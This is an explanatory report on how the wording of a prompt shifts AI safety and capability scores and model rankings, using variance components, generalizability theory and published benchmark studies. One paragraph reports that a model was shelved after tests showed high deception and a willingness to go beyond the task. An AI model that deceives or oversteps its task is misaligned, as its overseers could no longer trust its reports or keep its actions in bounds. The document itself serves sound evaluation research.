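# Model-by-Prompt Interaction in AI Safety Evaluation: How Prompt Choice Changes Scores and Rankings

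## What a safety score measures and where the prompt enters

In a safety evaluation of a language model, an evaluator sends the model a set of requests, grades the responses and reports a number, such as the share of harmful requests the model helped with. Evaluators use these numbers to track one model over time and to rank models against each other. They also have to decide how to word the instructions that go with each request, and most benchmarks use a single wording for every model.

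Even when every model gets the same test, a single prompt wording can favour some models over others, because a change of wording can raise one model's score and lower another's. Statisticians call this a *model-by-prompt interaction*, meaning the part of a model's score under a prompt that the model's average and the prompt's average do not predict. It can change which of two models looks safer. Testing more requests does not remove it if the wording around them stays the same.

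### From a single request to a ranking

An *item* is one test question, request or scenario in a benchmark. The evaluator usually puts it inside a *prompt template*, the fixed wording and layout that surround every item, and often adds a *system prompt*, a separate block of text that comes before the user's message and sets out the model's role and rules. The request itself can also be worded in different ways without changing its meaning, and each wording is a *surface form*.

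The documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, has examples of both kinds of fixed text. In a mathematics benchmark, the template contains instructions to solve the problem and end the reply with a line that begins "ANSWER:", and the software inserts each item below them. In a set of computer security questions, a system prompt gives the model the role of a security expert and instructions to reply in a few words.

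The model then produces a response, which a person or program grades. One way to grade is by rule. In the mathematics example, the software searches the response for the "ANSWER:" line and marks the item incorrect if the line is missing, even if the model solved the problem. A new template can therefore move a model's score without changing its mathematics, by changing how often the model produces the expected line. Models also differ in how reliably they follow such layout instructions. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem that rigid matching marks correct answers as wrong when a model phrases them in an unexpected way.

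The other way is to use a *judge*, a language model that grades responses by following its own instructions, the *judge prompt*. The mathematics example uses a judge as a second step. After the software finds an answer, the judge receives it with the reference solution and is asked whether the two expressions are equivalent. If the judge replies anything but "yes", the answer counts as incorrect. For some of its built-in graders, the UK AI Security Institute has the model under test grade its own responses unless the evaluator names a different judge, so two models compared under that default have different graders.

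Finally, the software averages the item scores, and sorting the models by their averages gives the ranking. The mathematics example reports accuracy with a standard error, which estimates how much the average would change if the evaluator drew a different set of items of the same kind. The average can also depend on how the evaluator worded the system prompt, the template and any judge prompt, but the standard error does not cover those choices.

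Scores can also vary by chance, because many models generate text partly at random and the same prompt can produce different responses from one run to the next. The *noise floor* is how much a result changes when the evaluator reruns the same prompt. A difference between two prompts means little unless it exceeds the noise floor.

### The rates, and how to compare two rankings

Safety work often uses two rates. The *unsafe compliance rate* is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives usable harmful content, so lower is better. *Over-refusal* is refusing a harmless request, such as how to kill a stuck process on a computer. The two rates should be considered together, because a model that refuses everything has an unsafe compliance rate of zero but is useless. A system prompt that urges caution may well reduce unsafe compliance but increase over-refusal. NAAIMES (2026), an international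 network of AI measurement bodies, notes in its guidance that evaluators can run refusal tests automatically. This makes it easy to send thousands of items through one template.

This report gives differences between rates in *percentage points*. An increase from 4% to 12%, for example, is 8 percentage points, although the rate has tripled.

To say how far two prompts agree about the order of several models, researchers use a *rank correlation*, where 1 means an identical order and −1 a complete reversal. Spearman's rho starts from each model's change in rank, *d*, between the two prompts. For *K* models without ties,

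ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1)).

If two prompts rank four models and only the top two swap places, the squared changes in rank sum to 2 and Spearman's rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If the whole order reverses, the changes are 3, 1, 1 and 3, their squares sum to 20, and rho is −1. Without ties, Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that both prompts put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. When the top two of four models swap, five pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

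Neither measure reflects how far apart the models' scores were. Two models separated by a tenth of a point can swap places through noise alone, and this lowers the rank correlation as much as a swap between adjacent models 20 points apart. A low rank correlation among near-equal models is therefore weak evidence of an interaction.

### Two tables, one with an interaction

Suppose an evaluator sends the same harmful requests to models A and B under two prompts and gets these unsafe compliance rates. (All the figures are invented.)

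| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| Model B | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| Average | 6% | 11% | 8.5% |

On the same requests, model A is safer than model B by 4 percentage points under prompt 1, but B is safer by 2 points under prompt 2.

A *main effect* is the average change in score when one factor (the model or the prompt) changes, taken across all levels of the other factors. Here, switching from prompt 1 to prompt 2 raises the average rate from 6% to 11%, so the prompt's main effect is 5 points. The model's main effect is only 1 point, the difference between average rates of 8% and 9%.

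If there were only main effects, the row and column averages would be enough to predict every cell. The overall average is 8.5%, model A's average is 0.5 points below it, and prompt 1's is 2.5 points below it, so A under prompt 1 should score 8.5 − 0.5 − 2.5 = 5.5%. It actually scores 4%, and the 1.5-point shortfall is the interaction. The other three cells also miss their predictions by 1.5 points. A under prompt 2 and B under prompt 1 are too high, and B under prompt 2 is too low. A quicker check is to compare how much each model's score rises from prompt 1 to prompt 2. A rises by 8 points and B by 2, but without an interaction they would rise by the same amount.

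Now compare a second invented table.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 9% | 6.5% |
| Model B | 8% | 13% | 10.5% |
| Average | 6% | 11% | 8.5% |

The prompt's main effect is again 5 points, but both models' scores rise by 5 points, so the interaction is zero. A is safer by 4 points whichever prompt the evaluator picks, so one prompt would be enough to rank these two models.

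It would not be enough to say how safe either model is. If a developer set a limit of 5%, model A would pass under prompt 1 and fail under prompt 2 in both tables. A main effect of the prompt complicates comparing a score with a fixed threshold, while the interaction complicates comparing models.

The first table shows a *crossover interaction*, meaning that changing the prompt reverses the order of two models. Many interactions are milder. If A had gone from 4% to 5% and B from 8% to 14%, A would have stayed ahead, but the gap would have widened from 4 points to 9. The ranking would have been the same under both prompts, but the size of A's advantage would have depended on the prompt.

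Release decisions now rest on such tests. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after internal safety and alignment tests, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task. An evaluator who tries only one prompt cannot detect the interaction, because the prompt 1 columns of the two tables are identical. Sending a hundred times as many requests under prompt 1 would only confirm the same 4% and 8%.

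### History: formats and instructions, 2023–2024

Researchers already knew that the form of a prompt affects scores. Three papers, one from October 2023 and two from January 2024, measured how this changes comparisons between models. All three used capability tasks.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts: capital letters, spacing, the separator between a label such as "Passage" and its text, and the numbering of answer options. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks and measured the spread, which is accuracy under the best format minus accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

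A large spread could be a main effect, with some formats lowering every model's score, so Sclar and colleagues also counted reversals. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, it trailed by at least 2 points under a different format about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items, which makes item noise a poor explanation.

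Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, studied 21 models on four text-classification datasets and looked at whether a good template for one model is also good for another. They scored 30 templates on each of 19 base models and compared the models' top-ten lists, dividing the number of templates on both lists by the number on either. The result exceeded 0.5 for only a few pairs of models, and models from the same family did not reliably share their best templates. To exceed 0.5, two lists must have seven templates in common. (Two lists picked at random from 30 would share three or four, so a low figure here still leaves room for some agreement.)

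In the third paper, *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the instructions themselves. They used a language model to paraphrase the instructions for a range of tasks, checked the paraphrases by hand, and kept roughly 175 to 240 valid versions per task. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. On 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases had a negative Kendall's tau, which means that the two wordings put most pairs of models in opposite orders. Some of the worst disagreements must be luck, because 175 paraphrases give more than 15,000 pairs to search and each paraphrase ran on only 100 items.

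A smaller finding from the same paper is harder to explain by a search for extremes. When Mizrahi and colleagues replaced "excludes" with "lacks", average performance fell by 28% for Flan-T5-large and rose by 46% for Flan-T5-XL, another size in the same Google model family. These opposite changes establish an interaction, but the percentages alone do not show that the two models swapped ranks.

The models in these studies are small and old by current standards, and all three papers graded answers by rule. Hua and colleagues later traced much of the reported sensitivity to rule-based grading. But Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) still found in *Brittlebench* that a single meaning-preserving change to the prompt alters the order of models in 63% of cases.

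## How an interaction distorts a comparison: the statistics

When two models are tested with a single prompt, the difference between their scores combines their average difference over all wordings with the interaction. If statisticians write each score as a sum, they can still estimate how large the interaction is likely to be and identify which kinds of extra testing reduce it.

### The parts of a score

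Start with one model's score on one item under one prompt in one run. In a safety test it could be 100 if the model complies with the harmful request and 0 if it doesn't, so that averages come out as percentages. Then

score = grand mean + model + prompt + item + model×prompt + model×item + prompt×item + remainder.

The *grand mean* is the average over every model, prompt and item. The other terms are departures from it, in points:

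- The *model* term is how far the model's own average lies above or below the grand mean. The *prompt* and *item* terms are the same thing for a prompt and for an item. These are the main effects.
- *Model×prompt* is the model-by-prompt interaction.
- *Model×item* is a model's particular weakness or strength on an item, whatever the wording. One model may refuse everything about drugs but help with picking locks, while another does the opposite.
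- *Prompt×item* is a wording's effect on a particular item for all models alike. A template that asks for numbered steps may draw more compliance on requests for a procedure than on requests for an insult.
- The *remainder* is whatever is left. It includes the three-way effect, model×prompt×item, which is one model's reaction to one wording of one item, and the luck of the individual run.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses an equation of this form, with extra terms for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Statisticians call it a *mixed model* because it has both fixed and random terms. Messing treats the language models as fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately and want to know about those specific models. Messing treats items and prompts as random, meaning that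 they represent a larger set the evaluator could have drawn from.

To find the interaction in a table of results, compute a residual for each cell:

interaction residual = cell mean − (model mean + prompt mean − grand mean).

In the first invented table above, the residual for model A under prompt 1 is 4 − (8 + 6 − 8.5) = −1.5 points. The residual for model B under prompt 2 is also −1.5, and the other two are +1.5.

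Model A is safer than model B by 1 point on average. The interaction adds 3 points to that lead under prompt 1, so A leads by 4, and subtracts 3 points under prompt 2, so B leads by 2.

Residuals of 1.5 points understate the interaction because the row and column averages are calculated from the same four scores and absorb part of it. The standard correction divides the sum of the squared residuals (here 9) by (models − 1) × (prompts − 1), which is 1. The result, 9, estimates the interaction's *variance component*, the variance that one source contributes to scores. Its square root is a standard deviation of 3 points.

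Nobody should trust an estimate from four cells, but 3 points is a realistic size. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, Messing estimated a standard deviation of 3.5 points for the interaction between models and scaffolds. (A scaffold is the software around a model that splits tasks and calls tools. Messing calls it a harness and counts each one as a different prompt.)

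### Which errors shrink, and with what

Suppose the evaluator tests A and B on the same *P* prompts and *I* items, runs every combination *R* times, and subtracts one model's average from the other's. The grand mean cancels because it is in both averages. The prompt terms also cancel, because a prompt that raises every model's rate by 5 points raises both averages by the same amount. The item and prompt×item terms cancel for the same reason.

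What remains is the true difference between the models plus the terms that belong to one model only. Averaging *n* independent draws divides their variance by *n*. The evaluator averages the model×prompt term over *P* prompts, the model×item term over *I* items, the three-way term over *P* × *I* combinations and the luck of the run over all *P* × *I* × *R* responses. Each of the two models contributes its own errors, which doubles the total:

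variance of the difference = 2 [σ²(model×prompt)/P + σ²(model×item)/I + σ²(model×prompt×item)/(PI) + σ²(run)/(PIR)].

The number of items appears under every term except the first. Only more prompts reduce the interaction's contribution.

Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of 3 points, the model×item term has a standard deviation of 30, and the other two terms are negligible. With 1,000 items and one prompt, the variance is 2 × (9/1 + 900/1,000) = 19.8, and its square root, the standard error, is 4.45 points. The table shows this design and three others. Its fourth column gives the chance that the test puts the models in the wrong order when one is truly better by 4 points, assuming normally distributed errors.

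| Items | Prompts | Standard error | Wrong order, true gap of 4 | False alarms, true gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6.00 | 25% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.45 | 18% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4.26 | 17% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.90 | 2% | 17% |

Using ten times as many items barely reduces the standard error under one prompt, which would still be 4.24 points with infinitely many items. The last two designs both need 10,000 responses from each model, but the one with ten prompts has less than half the standard error. With these numbers, the two sources of error are equal when there are 100 items for every prompt. An evaluator who has one prompt and more than 100 items is therefore reducing the smaller source of error by adding more items.

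The final column shows how often an evaluator would report a difference between two models that are equally good on average over prompts. The evaluator calculates the standard error from the items alone, as most evaluators do, and reports any difference larger than 1.96 standard errors. This rule should give a false alarm 5% of the time. With one prompt, it gives one 55% of the time for 1,000 items and 85% for 10,000. Adding items keeps shrinking the calculated standard error after the real one has levelled off, so the evaluator becomes more confident in a ranking that is not much more accurate.

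Messing found the same pattern in a simulation based on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The target was the average over three judges and five prompt wordings. With one judge and one judge prompt, ordinary 95% confidence intervals covered that average reasonably well at 100 matches, but only 78% of the time at 2,000. Both the choice of judge and the wording contributed to the low coverage, so the 78% doesn't measure a model-by-prompt interaction alone.

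The formula also assumes that a prompt's interaction effects on the two models are independent and equally variable. If one model is much more sensitive to wording than the other, 2σ²(model×prompt) becomes the sum of two different variances. If the same wordings tend to suit both models, part of the interaction cancels, as the main effect does. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' effects, the 4.45 points in the example would fall to 3.29. Even models from the same family may not show such a correlation, since Voronov and colleagues found that such models did not reliably share their best templates.

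### Why pairing on items is not enough

Evaluators can often make a comparison much more precise by looking at the two models item by item. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. If A and B are the two models' scores on an item, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is usually positive, because an item that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. An evaluator who treats the two scores as independent leaves out the covariance and overstates the error.

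Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The standard error of their difference is about 6 points without pairing and about 4 with it. Wang splits the remaining noise into *data noise*, which comes from sampling the questions, and *prediction noise*, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Averaging many answers per question removes most of the prediction noise and reduces the standard error to 1 or 2 points. The smallest difference the evaluator can reliably detect falls from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

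These gains seem to be common. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of correctness, Wang found that prediction noise was typically larger than the data noise left after pairing, so averaging over runs helps considerably. On many benchmarks, with one answer per question, the paired standard error of a difference was also about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score.

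None of this reduces the model-by-prompt interaction. A paired standard error measures how much the difference between A and B varies from one item to the next. Under a single prompt, the interaction adds the same amount to the difference on every item. This shifts the average difference without changing the spread, so the standard error is the same whether the interaction is zero or 10 points.

If pairing and averaging give a standard error of 1.5 points for the difference between two models under one prompt, and the interaction has a standard deviation of 3 points, the error in predicting the difference under other wordings is √(1.5² + 2 × 3²) = 4.5 points. The 1.5-point standard error applies only to the prompt that was tested.

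Wang lists prompt formatting as a possible further source of prediction noise, and suggests measuring such sources by making a new random choice for each question. Wang's appendix explains that averaging over questions works when chance acts on each question separately, as it does when a model samples an answer, but not for the random seed used in training, which affects all of a model's answers together. A template that stays the same throughout a test is like the training seed. If the evaluator drew a new wording for every question, the interaction would differ from question to question, and using more questions would average it out.

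### Telling an interaction from noise

A residual of 1.5 points could also be due to chance. If the evaluator ran each cell of the two-by-two table once, the residual combines the interaction with the chance variation of that run, and the evaluator cannot separate the two. Suppose that rerunning a cell typically moves its rate by 2 points (one standard deviation). Each residual combines four cells, each with a weight of one quarter, so chance alone gives it a standard deviation of 1 point. About 13% of tests of two models with no interaction would then produce residuals of 1.5 points or more.

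Ten runs per cell would reduce the standard deviation from luck to about 0.3 points, and 1.5 points would then be hard to attribute to luck. Repeated runs also let the evaluator correct the estimate of the interaction variance. The variance of 9 from the table includes the run-to-run variance of 4, so with one run per cell the interaction variance is about 5, which gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points instead of 3. In general, the evaluator subtracts the run-to-run variance divided by the number of runs per cell. Without repeated runs, the evaluator has no estimate of that variance to subtract, so all the luck is counted as interaction.

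Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, point out that with only one response per combination of model and prompt, a difference between two prompts could just as well have come from sampling. To avoid this, they asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten different prompts, and ran every combination 100 times. Their equation has no item term because there was only one task.

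With many items, a benchmark can provide evidence of a model-by-prompt interaction even from one run. If a new prompt raises A's rate relative to B's across most of 1,000 requests, chance is an unlikely explanation. But one run is not enough to distinguish a three-way interaction between model, prompt and request from chance. When a model refuses a request under one wording and complies under another, only repeated runs can show whether that difference is consistent.

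Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this. The model then always picks its most probable next word, but Messing notes that this hides the uncertainty without removing it. Haase and colleagues add that responses can still vary slightly because of how the hardware groups and orders its calculations.

### Fixed prompts and random prompts

Whether the interaction is an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose a company will deploy one of two models behind a system prompt it has already written, and needs to know which model is safer with that prompt. The prompt is *fixed*, and if it suits model A better, that is a good reason to choose A. The company should test many items but doesn't need to test other wordings of the prompt.

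Most published rankings are meant to apply beyond the prompt that produced them. A table that lists A as safer than B doesn't usually limit the comparison to one wording of the instructions, and readers will use the models with their own instructions. In such a comparison the prompt is *random*, meaning that it is one of many that would have served equally well. The interaction is then error, because another evaluator with a different reasonable prompt would get a different answer.

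Psychologists use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for drawing the broad conclusion from an analysis that supports only the narrow one. The name comes from *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (Clark, 1973), which criticised how researchers analysed experiments on language. Those researchers tested a sample of people on a sample of words and wanted conclusions about both people and words in general. Their statistics allowed for the chance that other people would have reacted differently, but not that other words would have produced a different result.

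Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated such experiments in *More on the Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* and found that tests that ignore one of the two samples can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended. The table above shows a similar failure, with a false-positive rate of 55% instead of the intended 5%.

The problem lasted for decades and spread well beyond language research. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*, found it throughout their field, for example in experiments where photographs of a few people represented a whole ethnic group. They showed that ignoring sampling variation in either participants or stimuli substantially biases the results, and recommended mixed models that treat both as random.

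Brain-imaging experiments with relatively many participants but few stimuli closely resemble a benchmark with thousands of items and one prompt. *Fixing the Stimulus-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy in Task fMRI* (2017) reports that effects in such experiments became much smaller once the analysis treated the stimuli as random, likely because the experiments used so few of them.

Treating prompts as random is open to the objection that nobody draws them at random. An evaluator writes one or asks a language model for paraphrases. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, concedes that random sampling is seldom literally true of educational tests but defends it as a useful idealization. A better reason comes from Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), who point out in their work on the statistics of language experiments that there are far too many possible sentences to list,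 so any set of them has to be a sample. The same is true of prompts. The alternative, treating the one prompt in use as the only prompt of interest, is also an assumption, and it is false for a general ranking.

A harder problem is deciding which prompts belong to the larger set. Messing requires all the variants to measure the same thing, so they must keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, one variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before the answer. Messing excluded that variant. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the error variance from under 3% to 70%. A reported interaction is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the prompts.

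### Generalizability theory

*The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, 1972) sets out *generalizability theory*, a general method for such problems that was developed in educational testing. Older test theory divided a score into a true score and a single error term. In generalizability theory, the investigator splits the error by source, using variance components, and states the range of conditions to which the result should apply.

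*An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the method with an invented writing exam. Students respond to several essay prompts, and several raters grade each essay. The estimated variance components are 0.25 for students, 0.15 for the student×prompt interaction, 0.04 for the student×rater interaction and 0.12 for the remainder. The student×prompt component reflects how much the students' ranking changes from one essay prompt to another, so it corresponds directly to the model-by-prompt interaction.

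The *generalizability coefficient*, *G*, is a number from 0 to 1 for how well a test would reproduce the same differences with newly drawn conditions:

G = variance of true differences / (variance of true differences + relative error variance).

*Relative* error is error in comparing one student with another, so it excludes the main effects of prompts and raters. With three essay prompts and two raters, it is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09, and *G* is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. The coefficient for comparing a student with a fixed pass mark also counts the main effects as error, and is 0.68.

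If the examiner treats the three essay prompts as fixed, *G* rises to 0.88, even though the students' answers are the same. The student×prompt variance of 0.05 now counts as part of the true differences instead of error, because the exam is now supposed to measure how well students do on these three prompts. Brennan writes that the examiner can then draw no inference about what would happen with other prompts.

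The same calculation works for models. The relative error variance is the bracketed expression in the formula for a difference, before doubling. Suppose the models in a ranking have true averages with a standard deviation of 5 points, and keep the other numbers from the earlier example. With 1,000 items and one random prompt, *G* is 25/(25 + 9.9), or 0.72. With 10,000 items it is 0.73, and with 1,000 items and ten prompts it is 0.93. Treating the single prompt as fixed raises *G* from 0.72 to 0.97 on the same data. Benchmark developers could honestly report either value, so *G* is meaningless unless they also state which conditions are random.

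*G* also depends on which models are in the ranking. If their averages had a standard deviation of 2 points, the design with 1,000 items and one prompt would have a *G* of only 0.29. Adding a few very weak models to a leaderboard raises *G* without making comparisons among the top models any more precise. Brennan's 2003 report advises that coefficients should almost always be reported with their error variances. For someone choosing between two models, the standard error of the difference is more useful than *G*.

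Once investigators have estimated the components, they can evaluate new designs without running them. This is called a *design study*, or *D-study* (the D originally stood for "decision"). As in the formula for a difference, they divide each component by the number of conditions the new design averages over.

In Brennan's exam, going from three essay prompts to six would raise *G* from 0.74 to 0.82. The classical formula for lengthening a test predicts 0.85, because it assumes all error shrinks as the test gets longer. But extra essay prompts don't reduce the disagreement between raters, just as extra items don't reduce a model-by-prompt interaction.

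A D-study can also find designs that are more reliable with fewer ratings. In *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment*, Brennan works through a test in which the student×task interaction was the largest component. Five tasks with three raters each (15 ratings per student) gave a *G* of 0.73, while ten tasks with one rater each (10 ratings per student) gave 0.82.

An evaluator can do something similar with models by dividing the 1,000 items among the ten prompts, 100 to each, instead of sending every item through every prompt. If both models get the same allocation, this takes 1,000 responses from each, the same as a test with a single prompt. The model×prompt interaction still averages over ten prompts, and the model×item term over 1,000 items. Only the three-way term and random variation between runs average over fewer responses than in the full design. If those two had a combined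 standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be 2.3 points, compared with 1.9 for the full design and 4.6 for one prompt.

The weak point of any D-study is its estimates of the variance components, which are poor when there are few prompts. In the first invented table, A's average lead is 1 point, and the standard error calculated from its leads under the two prompts is 3. With two prompts, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7 rather than 1.96, so the interval extends 38 points in each direction. Two prompts may be enough to reveal a problem, but they are far too few to measure it. With ten prompts, the multiplier would be 2.3.

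### Percentage points and odds

These calculations all use percentage points, and the size of an interaction depends on that choice. Suppose a change of prompt multiplies every model's odds of answering correctly (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.5. A model at 50% has odds of 1, which become 1.5, so its score rises to 60%. A model at 90% has odds of 9, which become 13.5, so its score rises to 93.1%. One model gains 10 points and the other about 3, so there is an interaction in percentage points. There is no interaction in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because both models gain the same amount, about 0.41.

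Conversely, a table with no interaction in percentage points can have one in log-odds. In the second invented table, both models' unsafe compliance rates rose by 5 points, but the rise from 4% to 9% multiplies the odds by about 2.4, while the rise from 8% to 13% multiplies them by only about 1.7.

The choice of scale matters especially for safety scores, because many of them lie close to 0% or 100%. A model with an unsafe compliance rate of 1% cannot improve by 5 points, while a model at 20% can. Some of the interaction between a very safe model and a less safe one may therefore come from the limit at zero. Log-odds have no such limit, and statisticians often prefer them for rates. When Messing repeated the MMLU analysis on that scale, the prompts' share of the error variance rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. But points are better for estimating how many harmful answers a model will give per thousand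 requests, because a rise from 20% to 25% adds 50 harmful answers per thousand, while a rise from 1% to 2% adds 10.

A crossover does not depend on the scale. In the first invented table, A's rate is below B's under prompt 1 and above it under prompt 2, and any rescaling that preserves the order of the rates preserves this reversal. An evaluator who finds that two models swap places by more than noise can explain therefore doesn't have to defend a choice of scale.

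## Experiments that change the template on capability benchmarks

Most of the evidence on whether a new template can change model rankings comes from capability benchmarks, because their questions have known right answers and are easy to grade. Two recent studies seem to disagree. *Brittlebench* (October 2026) finds that small changes to a prompt often reorder models, while *Flaw or Artifact?* (September 2025) attributes most such findings to poor scoring. The disagreement is smaller when scoring failures, close scores and real changes in the models' answers are considered separately.

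### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues took existing benchmarks and altered the prompts in 15 ways, which fall into four groups:

- *Word-level changes* add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete common words such as "of".
- *Padding* puts five quotation marks, spaces or newlines at each end of the text.
- *Augmentation* adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
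- *Paraphrasing* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to reword the question, by changing its vocabulary, its syntax or anything it likes.

Padding changes the template because it adds the same text to every item. Typos and paraphrases alter the text of each item individually. Some of these changes are large. At the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of getting typos.

The comparison only makes sense if the right answer stays the same, so Romanou and colleagues checked the four riskiest changes (typos, deleted words, split words and merged words). GPT-5 compared 2,400 altered questions with the originals and found five that had lost essential information. For example, deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities ambiguous. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of it. With 6% disagreement, GPT-5's check can't establish that only 0.2% of the questions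 lost information, but changes of meaning are probably too rare to explain the largest effects.

The main experiments used six multiple-choice benchmarks on general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. Six of the eight models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. These were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three of Meta's Llama models. The other two were GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

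Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark with the original prompts and again after a single change. The rankings differed in 63% of cases. Without solved examples in the prompt, the average Spearman's rho between the two rankings was 0.63 for newlines and 0.67 for quotation marks, but 0.88 for split words and 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. With solved examples, the averages ranged from 0.74 to 0.97.

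Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six models gives a rho of 0.94, so an average of 0.91 amounts to one or two such swaps per benchmark. An average of 0.63 is slightly worse than one model falling three places. The 63% includes swaps between models with almost equal scores, and Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so there is no estimate of how high this figure would be from run-to-run noise alone.

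Their accuracy figures are more informative. The table gives each open-weight model's average over the six benchmarks, in percent, without examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original | Quotation marks | Persona | New vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 62.0 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 68.5 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 59.8 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
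| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 54.2 | 59.4 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 21.9 | 28.7 | 46.2 |

Quotation marks lower the models' scores by 11 points on average, but the drop ranges from 5 points for Qwen3 32B to 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 8B goes from 3 points ahead of Qwen3 4B to 7 points behind. The same reversal happens when the prompt includes solved examples (from 2 points ahead to 19 behind), so it is hard to attribute to chance. Adding a persona lowers Llama 3.1 8B's score by 15 points and the Qwen3 models' scores by less than 1.

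By comparison, paraphrasing hardly changes the average score, but it can still reverse the order of two models with close scores. Paraphrasing with new vocabulary raises Llama 3.1 70B's score by 2 points and lowers Llama 3.3 70B's by 1, which is enough to reverse their order. The other two kinds of paraphrase also reverse it, but none of the three does when the prompt includes examples.

By the calculation from the previous section, the interaction has a standard deviation of roughly 4.7 points when the original prompts are compared with the quotation-mark version, and roughly 1.1 points when they are compared with the new-vocabulary version. Both figures include random variation between runs and any scoring failures.

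### Why flipped answers are not an interaction

*Brittlebench* also has a measure of how often a model's answers flip between right and wrong. Give each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. For one model on one benchmark, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of these numbers into two parts:

total variance = variance of the items' averages + average variance within an item across prompts.

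The first part is large when some questions are consistently hard for the model and others easy. The second is large when the model answers the same question correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under another. This prompt-related part made up about half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than 25% for the commercial ones.

These shares can reach 100% even when the model-by-prompt interaction is zero, so they are not estimates of it. Suppose a model answers two questions under two prompts, and gets the first right only under prompt 1 and the second only under prompt 2. Each question averages 0.5 across the prompts, so the question averages don't vary and the prompts account for 100% of the variance. Yet the model scores 50% under either prompt. If a second model behaves in the same way, the two tie under both prompts and the interaction is zero.

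The gap between two models can also change when the prompt-related share is small. Suppose a model scores about 70% on a 1,000-question benchmark, and a new prompt turns 30 of its right answers into wrong ones but doesn't change the other model's answers. The gap moves by 3 points, although the prompt-related share for the first model is less than 4%.

In the terms of the previous section, the share combines the prompt's main effect, the prompt×item effect, the model×prompt interaction, the three-way effect and luck. Because Romanou and colleagues calculated it separately for each model, it can't distinguish effects shared by all models from those specific to one.

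The share is also an upper bound, because with single runs the prompt-related part includes random variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and add that more aggressive changes would raise the share. "About half" therefore describes how these models responded to these 15 changes.

### How much comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that the scoring makes models look much more sensitive to the template than they are. They tested seven models (four small open-weight ones, two from OpenAI and one from Google) on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The templates for multiple-choice questions differed in their instructions, in whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers, and in the requested answer format.

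They first graded the open-weight models' multiple-choice answers by *log-likelihood scoring*. The software compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and takes the most probable option as the answer, without reading a response. This can go wrong when the template leads the model to begin its reply with something other than an option. For example, one template asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this template will start with "I", so the probabilities of the options at that point may be a poor guide to which one it would have chosen.

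On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25%, which is what guessing would give, to 90% under this method, depending on the template. Changing the answer labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of the four open-weight models.

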